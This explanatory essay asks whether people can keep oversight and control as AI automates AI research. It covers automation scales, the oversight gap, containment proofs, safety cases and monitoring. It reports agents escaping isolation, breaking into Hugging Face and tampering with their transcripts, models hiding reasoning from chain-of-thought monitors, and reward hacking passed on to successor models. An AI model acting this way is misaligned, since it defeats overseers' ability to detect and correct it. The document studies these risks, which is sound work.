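# Can people control, or take part in, the making of increasingly general AI?

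## What it means to take part in, oversee and control the making of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development is the work of designing, training, testing and releasing AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all of it. Companies now hand a growing share to AI systems, which raises the questions of whether people will keep taking part in the work and whether they can control where it leads. Both became pressing in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment's main finding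 was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up came from AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The stages of AI research

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training a model means adjusting it on huge quantities of data, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Much research consists of finding out beforehand what will make that computation worthwhile. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. These four roughly follow Owen's 2024 interview study, *Interviewing AI researchers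 on automation of AI R&D*.

An idea might be that a new technique will improve performance, or that some odd behaviour has a particular cause. Researchers have more ideas than they have computing power ("compute") to test, so somebody has to decide which ones to try. Senior staff tend to make that choice. Anthropic describes junior employees as carrying out tasks that someone else specified, more experienced ones as working out how to reach a goal they are given, and the most senior as deciding which problems are worth working on.

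Designing an experiment means turning the idea into a comparison whose result could support or contradict it. The researcher collects or generates the data, chooses what to compare, and decides how to measure success. The next step is to code the experiment. Chan and colleagues treat coding as part of design, but it deserves separate mention because the person's job has changed. Engineers used to write and debug the program themselves. Now they often describe what the program should do, give the task to a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs on its own), and review the result.

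A large training run has to be monitored, whereas a small experiment needs only a command to start it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes this work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Some staff follow runs in progress, catch problems as they emerge and fix runs that falter, while others keep the computing clusters working. Chan and colleagues add that the job relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. This work is also changing. According to Anthropic, when a routine upgrade there began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the incident. About two hours later, Claude had identified the one debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix.

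When results come in, a researcher has to judge whether an apparent gain is real or due to chance in one run, and decide what to try next. AI systems already draw the charts and pick out patterns across runs. The last decision is whether to release the finished model, to whom, and with what safeguards. It falls outside research in the narrow sense, and the executives who make it may not have written any of the model's code.

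These stages involve choices about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to stop. Together these choices make up direction-setting, where Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage. One of its projects, published in April 2026, shows how small the human share can become when people only set the direction. Agents running on Claude received an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This took little of their time, but the rubric determined what would count as success in everything the agents did.

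### Automation and recursive self-improvement

Chan and colleagues define AI research automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of this process, and stress that it comes in degrees. One company might use a model only to suggest hypotheses, while another might deploy teams of artificial researchers from the first idea to the final analysis. Automating a task also doesn't necessarily remove people from it, since they may move from doing experiments to verifying them.

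Recursive self-improvement is an older and more demanding idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the strict modern sense, an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor without human work, and the successor does the same. This definition doesn't require an explosion. Anthropic uses the term for a system that could develop its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point.

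In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research literature, Wen (2026) adds the condition that gains must feed back into the capacity to produce further gains. A program that repeatedly tunes itself by one fixed procedure is therefore not improving recursively. The studies Wen reviews show systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They do not show unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

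Companies often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something much weaker. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, found that some define it as any feedback from AI on improving models, and others as full autonomy. By the looser definition, it began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the same story that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each new model at his company xAI "is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated.

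OpenAI's "RSI Index" measures how well a model can take part in AI research. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese-language primer, explains that the test covers tasks such as troubleshooting research systems and optimising training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The test does not measure whether an improved model is also better at making the next improvement, and OpenAI has not published the full tasks or their weights, so a score of 57.9% does not show that models are more than halfway to recursive self-improvement.

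*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, offers clearer terms. Its author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. In "weak recursion", a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the material for more railways. In "strong recursion", the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which the author believes has never happened. The author distinguishes the two by who specifies the tasks. METR measured faster improvement on *well-specified* tasks, and the author suspects that human researchers usually specify them, working toward goals that managers set. This is a good test, but the author only suspects that Anthropic works this way internally, and the redactions make this hard for readers to confirm.

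Loose use of terms has already confused public reporting. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Hyperdimensional. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* described the company's disclosures as a warning that it might soon reach recursive self-improvement, but progress can accelerate dramatically while people still choose every goal and approve every release.

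In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. A model that writes training code contributes to a different model rather than changing itself, and a company then trains that new model with chips, electricity and money that people supply. If there is a self in the strict sense, it is the whole line of successive systems, which continues only as long as someone or something keeps supplying these resources.

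### What "increasingly general" means

An AI system is more general the wider the range of tasks it can handle without special preparation for each. A model that drafts contracts, debugs code and works through mathematical proofs is far more general than a chess program. Artificial general intelligence refers to some high level of generality, which The Indian Express describes as the point where automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. Researchers disagree about where that point is and how to test for it. Judging whether AI is increasingly general only requires comparing new systems with their predecessors.

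One rough way to make the comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the results of many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score, as the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* explains. But benchmarks favour what is easy to measure. Epoch AI itself says that the tests behind METR's measure of task length miss much of what research demands, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success.

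AI might become able to automate AI research without becoming general. Financial Express distinguishes self-improvement, a process, from general intelligence, a level of ability, and notes that a system need not be able to write poetry to excel at machine-learning research. Anthropic, however, expects an automated AI researcher's skills to carry over to the rest of science. If research skill is narrow, AI could take over the making of AI while remaining poor at much else. If it transfers, the systems that displace AI researchers will soon be able to do many other people's work too.

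### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Oversight requires both understanding and control, so a researcher who sees what has gone wrong but cannot halt the run lacks it, as does a manager who can halt the run but cannot tell when to.

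The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a research process needs (the demand) and how much it gets. Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight people achieve from their capacity, which is what they could achieve with the expertise, staff and tools they have. A company may leave ample capacity unused out of negligence or to save money. How much oversight a process needs depends partly on preference, because checking takes time and people differ over how much delay to accept for how much safety. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on what would raise or lower demand and leave its absolute level open.

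Suppose a team adds 100 changes a day to its code, and each deserves a careful reading. Its engineers have the time and skill to read 60 but, with a deadline near, read only 30. Demand is 100, capacity is 60, and the gap, meaning the number of changes that don't get a careful reading, is 70. If AI agents then raise output to 400 changes a day and free enough of the engineers' time for them to read 120, capacity doubles, but the gap grows to 280 even if the engineers read all 120.

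Automation can reduce the demand for oversight if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people, or increase it if they make more. They may make more because they lack ability, because an attacker has planted bad examples in their training data, or because they have learned to satisfy the measure of success without doing the intended task (reward hacking). Even if the error rate stays the same, faster researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per day for someone to review. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. The stakes of each decision can also rise. If one generation of models brings a much larger jump in ability than the last did, the choice to train it deserves more scrutiny.

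Automating AI research could either strengthen or weaken people's capacity to oversee it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor AI agents continuously, which nobody would accept for human researchers, and automation could speed up the development of monitoring tools. But automated research may produce results that people struggle to follow, for instance because they rely on new mathematics. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. And researchers who stop working directly with the code may lose the detailed knowledge that helped them spot errors. This is a problem for plans to keep people as overseers while AI does the work, because some of an overseer's skill comes from doing the work.

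People can achieve more or less oversight than their capacity for it would suggest. A company may check more when tools become cheaper. An engineer who gets used to good results may start giving agents instructions without watching what they do. People can also use the time that automation frees for oversight to make models more capable instead, which adds to the demand for oversight. Most of these mechanisms are plausible but have not been measured, and Chan and colleagues propose a set of metrics because there is so little data on which of them dominate.

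### Participation without control, and control without participation

Participation means doing part of the research, whether or not one decides its outcome. Control means having the power to steer, correct or stop the work. In a small laboratory the same few people usually have both, which is perhaps why people who discuss "keeping humans in the loop" so often treat them as the same thing.

A researcher who designs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to do next both takes part in the research and controls it. If she hands the coding to an AI agent, she takes part in less of the work, but she need not have less control over it, as long as she can still tell a sound result from a faulty one and act on that judgment.

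A reviewer who can only say yes does part of the work and puts her name on the approval, but the outcome would be the same without her. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that human engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check in time what AI agents have done. This can happen even if the reviewer formally keeps her right to refuse. If agents submit more changes than she can read, and every refusal holds up her colleagues, she stops using that right.

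A company's board, by contrast, has control without doing any of the research. It sets goals, approves spending and can replace the chief executive, as boards do in every industry. This control counts as oversight, in Chan and colleagues' sense, only to the extent that the board understands what it is approving, and for that it depends on what others tell it. Control could also stay with humans but be held by very few of them. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few checks inside or outside the company.

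An outsider, such as a citizen or a scientist at another institution, ordinarily neither takes part in making AI nor controls it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by admitting that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), another Associated Press story, notes that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies themselves. METR's researchers saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They came to understand Anthropic's research better than almost anyone else outside the company, but had no power to direct or halt it.

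Participation and control can each exist without the other, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A developer could dismiss most of its researchers while its board kept firm control. It could also keep employing thousands of researchers to approve work that none of them can judge.

### Epoch AI's scale of automation

Most published figures on automation concern participation. The most widely used scale comes from Epoch AI, which in June 2026 divided the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It rates each task from 0 to 5. Epoch AI patterned its list on O\*NET, a database of American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to be used for this.

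| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing of value | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
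| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites corrections. It also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways unlike today's research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out what mattered.

Anthropic adopted the scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it builds from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index put 26% of the company's AI research at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5. Mint reports that a level 5 system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, says that Anthropic intends its measurements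 to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement. A percentage can show this only loosely because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress became self-reinforcing. Even a small amount of remaining human work might delay everything else.

At level 4 the AI "leads", but a person still supervises and approves the work, which headlines about AI leading research tend to leave out. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the work, however. One engineer might trace the reasoning behind each change before approving it, while another approves changes because the automatic tests passed. Both are supervising level-4 work, but only the first has oversight of it. A higher level also doesn't always mean less control. A system that restarts failed training jobs unaided may be at level 5 for that task and still be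 simple to inspect and easy to switch off.

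## The view that people will be pushed out and lose control

At level 4 of Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises the AI and approves its work. Many researchers expect developers to drop that person too, and some fear that people will then lose control of the process. Their argument goes as follows:

1. AI systems will become able to do every stage of AI research.
2. Competition will reward developers who remove people from the work, because people are slow.
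3. People will be unable to follow research at that speed and volume.
4. Faults and unwanted aims that nobody notices will pass from one generation of models to the next.
5. People will therefore lose the power to correct the process.

The claims about what AI can do, what people can follow and what models inherit are factual, although nobody can yet test them on the systems in question. The claim about competition concerns incentives, which companies and governments can change. A developer could accept all the factual claims and still hope to keep control by working more slowly.

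### From Wiener and Good to gradual disempowerment

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people can't intervene before it has finished. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), concluded that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. Elsewhere he illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in a passage that *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes at length. A father wishes on the paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's point was that learning machines carry out instructions just as literally.

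Wiener's machine carries out a purpose that people gave it. I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 would also design its successors. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People would then stop taking part in the work because they would no longer need to invent anything, and their control would depend on the machine's cooperation.

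Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a machine seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, they say, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A state has much less reason to represent its citizens if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their labour. As AI replaces human work, this dependence weakens, and the effect spreads from one system to another because companies that gain by replacing people can spend the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion. People might stay rich while losing their say in what the economy produces, or they might become unable to afford land and energy.

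Kulveit and colleagues only mention that a similar argument could apply to research, but it is easy to extend. A company that needs its researchers has to listen to them, because they can refuse a task, resign or tell outsiders what they have seen. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the race to self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A company loses less from such a resignation when it needs its researchers less.

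*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while some indispensable stage of AI research still needed people, those people would keep their leverage, however much other work they had lost.

### The case for each premise

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of the modern argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. AI research may be automated before other work because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies with unmatched data on their own workflows.

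They also extrapolate from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. This length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, AI will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They call the extrapolation tentative and acknowledge that GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Epoch AI's reservations about METR's test tasks also apply to the extrapolation.

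Some earlier doubts about AI's abilities now look wrong, however. In 2025, Ege Erdil of the startup Mechanize said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering by itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. Erdil also said that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder, and nobody has yet disproved that.

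If AI reaches the level of top researchers, companies could run many copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on a test of research skill in which models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level models need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses its computers for nothing else.

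To see how quickly such a workforce could improve AI, they write the quality of AI software as A and the amount of research labour as E, and assume that quality grows as follows:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, labour (E) rises in proportion to the level of software (A), so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

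Averaging existing estimates for three fields of AI research gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. AI would then be advancing more than ten times as fast as today, so during a one-month safety review it would advance as much as it now does in ten months.

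These numbers are uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for λ divided by β extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which could keep the loop from accelerating at all. But people could lose track of the work with much less than a tenfold acceleration. In the earlier example of the code reviewers, output only had to quadruple for the oversight gap to grow.

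Competition gives companies a reason to remove people from AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One, a professor, predicted that once AI could run whole research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that hand control to AI. They add that the mere expectation of automation discourages investment in human skills. If students expect AI to take over machine-learning research, fewer will spend years learning it, and companies that want people to check their AI systems may struggle to find any.

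Competing companies still have reason to keep some checks. A large training run can occupy a company's chips for three months or more, so a reviewer who catches a bug before it starts may save far more time than the review takes. Checks whose benefits go to other people or arrive years later are often the most important for control, but companies have less reason to keep them. One example is a search for an unwanted aim that has no effect on sales.

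People may be unable to follow the work because there is too much of it or because it is too hard, and either problem gets worse if they lose the skills they gain by doing it themselves. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI might one day achieve things in ways it could not explain to people, much as nobody could make a 10-year-old understand how a language model works. If there is too much work to follow, a company can slow down or read a sample of it, but neither helps if nobody can understand the work.

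If AI models passed their faults on to their successors, a lapse in oversight would become a lasting loss of control. A model that helps to build its successor may generate training data, write the program that scores the successor's answers, and run the tests before release. If the model is prone to reward hacking, it might produce data that teach the successor the same habit, and tests that fail to detect it. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that, without sufficient oversight, misaligned systems (with aims their developers did not intend) could "poison" the development of successors.

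The paper cites a July 2026 incident as evidence that AI agents can escape human control. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such tampering threatens the records people would use to find a fault. But the agents were not building a successor, and the paper gives no example of a model passing an unwanted aim to the next generation.

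### Who holds the view, and how firmly

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, holds a cautious version of this view, which its directors set out in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that fully automated recursive self-improvement had become much closer in recent months, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Their warning is about what could happen if nothing changes, which is a weaker claim than a forecast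 that people will lose control.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported this conclusion but left out the high uncertainty. It also cites the institute's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. These figures support the premise about AI's abilities, but showing that people are losing control would also require evidence that oversight is improving more slowly than those abilities.

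Chan, Winter and colleagues also treat loss of control as a serious possibility, but they don't predict it. They note that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would give society time to respond, and that AI could also speed up safety research. Their advice to policymakers assumes that people can still steer the process. The views of Pachocki and Clark carry some weight because both work for companies trying to automate AI research. But the former UK minister Darren Jones acknowledged, in a letter quoted by LBC, that some critics dismiss the industry's warnings as "marketing hype" before stock-market listings.

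Some individuals make firmer statements. LBC reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is for extinction, but people could also lose control of AI research and survive.

The best evidence on how widely researchers share the worry comes from Field and colleagues, who invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen transcripts included a fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, but only six included a worry that people would lose their jobs or relevance.

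Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the experts thought automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. The article conflates recursive self-improvement with the explosion that might follow, which makes the group sound more united than it was.

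Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched systems improve, but they had also chosen to work at places where people believe in rapid progress. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, though the paper's abstract puts the count at 17 out of 25. If companies do keep them internal, outsiders will find it harder to notice problems.

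Ten participants came through professional contacts and referrals, so the sample was not random. One author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. Two of the three authors, Douglas and Krueger, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is therefore better evidence of why researchers worry than of how common that worry is in the field.

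### The claim that control is impossible in principle

Some researchers go further and argue that nobody could fully control a sufficiently intelligent machine, whatever precautions they took. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) offer a mathematical proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

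The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a perfect safety checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where T can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program gets to the harmful part only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts, and does not if T runs forever.
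4. Give this new program to the checker. Its answer about harm also reveals whether T halts.
5. Because T and I could be any program and any input, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so no perfect safety checker exists.

To apply this to superintelligence, the authors assume that such a machine could simulate any program on any input. They define containment as a strategy that stops the machine whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. This would require the perfect checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

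*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, accepts the proof but disputes what follows from it. It observes that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to verify, and could in principle design an AI system that never runs arbitrary programs. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who considers powerful AI uncontainable, grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

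Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that existing methods for proving programs correct work only on highly restricted programs. A machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and would take in the state of the whole world. This is a good reason to expect verification to be difficult, but it does not make it impossible, because people write checkable programs every day in languages that also allow uncheckable ones.

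The theorem also doesn't rule out imperfect control. The paper acknowledges that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate above zero. Its definition of containment requires the control strategy to let every harmless program run. The proof therefore allows a stricter strategy that runs only the programs it has proved safe and blocks all others, though this would reject many harmless and useful programs.

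Alfonseca believes that full control of human-level AI would also be impossible. He asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). No one can, but employers and courts correct people's mistakes without total control over them. The practical question about AI research is whether people can notice and correct serious faults in time, a much lower standard than the theorem's.

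Meeting even that standard could be very hard. CSER's researchers stress that complex programs may have unintended and unforeseen consequences, which they regard as a great potential source of risk. Training a frontier model, for example, produces billions of numbers that no engineer wrote and that no one can read as they would read ordinary code. So developers do not currently build these models in the checkable form that the reply refers to, although no theorem prevents them from trying.

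### Where the argument is weakest

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people who can't follow the research can't correct it. People often correct processes that they don't understand in detail. A company can halt a training run, go back to an earlier model or refuse to release a new one without knowing how the model works. But it needs a sign that something is wrong, and it has to be willing to stop despite what it would lose.

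Gradual disempowerment is the best answer to this objection. Each time a company delegates another task to AI, the decision may look sensible and the results may improve, so there is no warning of a problem. By the time somebody finds a serious fault, the people who understood the old process may have left, and stopping may mean losing the lead to a rival. A company can thus keep the formal power to halt its research while becoming less and less able to use it.

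That answer assumes that serious faults stay hidden until late. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee, but other AI systems could read the logs, test the code and bring suspicious cases to a person. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved challenge. If researchers solve it before developers remove the remaining people, people could keep control of the research even if they lose most of their part in it.

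## The view that people can stay in charge with AI doing much of the checking

People who hold this view accept much of the pessimists' argument. They expect AI to do most AI research and don't expect anyone to read all of it. But they think people can stay in charge by setting the goals, having trustworthy AI systems check the work, inspecting samples of it, and making the final decision about what to train and release.

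The earlier example of the code reviewers shows how this might work. AI agents submit 400 changes a day, and the engineers can read only 120. Suppose ten of the 400 contain a serious fault, and an AI checker reads them all and catches nine. The engineers read everything it flags and a random tenth of the changes it passes, roughly 40 a day. One fault a day gets past the checker, so the engineers find a missed fault about once every ten days. Over a few months they can estimate how often the checker fails, though most of the faults it misses will stay in the code. Their main job is now to monitor the checker. The arrangement works only if they recognise a fault when they read one, and if a missed fault a day does little lasting harm.

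### OpenAI's aim of keeping people in the loop

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper on intelligence explosions, set out a version of this view in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He argues that the core challenge of automating AI research is to keep people part of the process and leave the future in humanity's hands. He doesn't specify what work people would do.

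He thinks AI has to help with its own supervision because developers don't understand their models well enough. No satisfactory theory predicts how the values a model learns in training will carry over to new situations, and he doubts that people will find one soon without more powerful AI. He therefore wants automated researchers to work on ways of monitoring models and on alignment, which he describes as getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. In the meantime, developers have to test and watch what their models do.

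OpenAI's main bet has been chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. During training, OpenAI tries to grade only the outcome, not the written reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. A person or another AI system can read the reasoning for signs of trouble.

According to Pachocki, this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity will make up for some of the lost reliability.

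Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he called for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination. He also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. Pessimists expect this same competitive pressure to push people out of the process.

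### Safety cases for training runs

Pachocki wants developers to build up "safety cases" as their models become more capable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying it earlier, to training. Under this proposal, a developer would have to document why any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is safe before continuing it.

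*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a training run. The safety case must cover how the team trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. AI agents do some of the groundwork, such as finding and repairing training tasks that a model could pass by reward hacking. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

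OpenAI already had a monitoring system of this kind in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to people, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

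The 30-minute rule addresses rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who can't work out what happened is supposed to stop the run. People therefore need less understanding to exercise control. But they see only the cases that the automated layers send them, so they rely on AI to recognise trouble.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI had begun using them and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also said that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on keeping models in isolated environments.

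thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on OpenAI's decision to cancel a model release, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry miles ahead of its current practice. An obvious weakness is that the same company writes the case, reviews it and profits from the model. The proposal partly addresses this by giving auditors access to verify the case.

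### Scalable oversight

A safety case depends on people's ability to judge the evidence in it. Scalable oversight refers to methods people use, usually with help from AI, to supervise systems that outperform them at the task. These methods rely on work being easier to check than to do. For example, finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be beyond a supercomputer, but once someone supplies them, an ordinary computer can confirm the answer instantly. Some AI research is also easier to check than to do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their AI agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them.

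Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves how often a model lies. The agent submits 3,000 lines of code with the result, more than anyone has time to read.

With **AI critique**, a second system checks the work for mistakes. It might flag line 812 for letting some test questions into the training data, and the person then has to understand only that line and its context. This assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, and that the critic will find and flag the serious flaws. If it flags nothing, the work may be sound, or the critic may have missed something.

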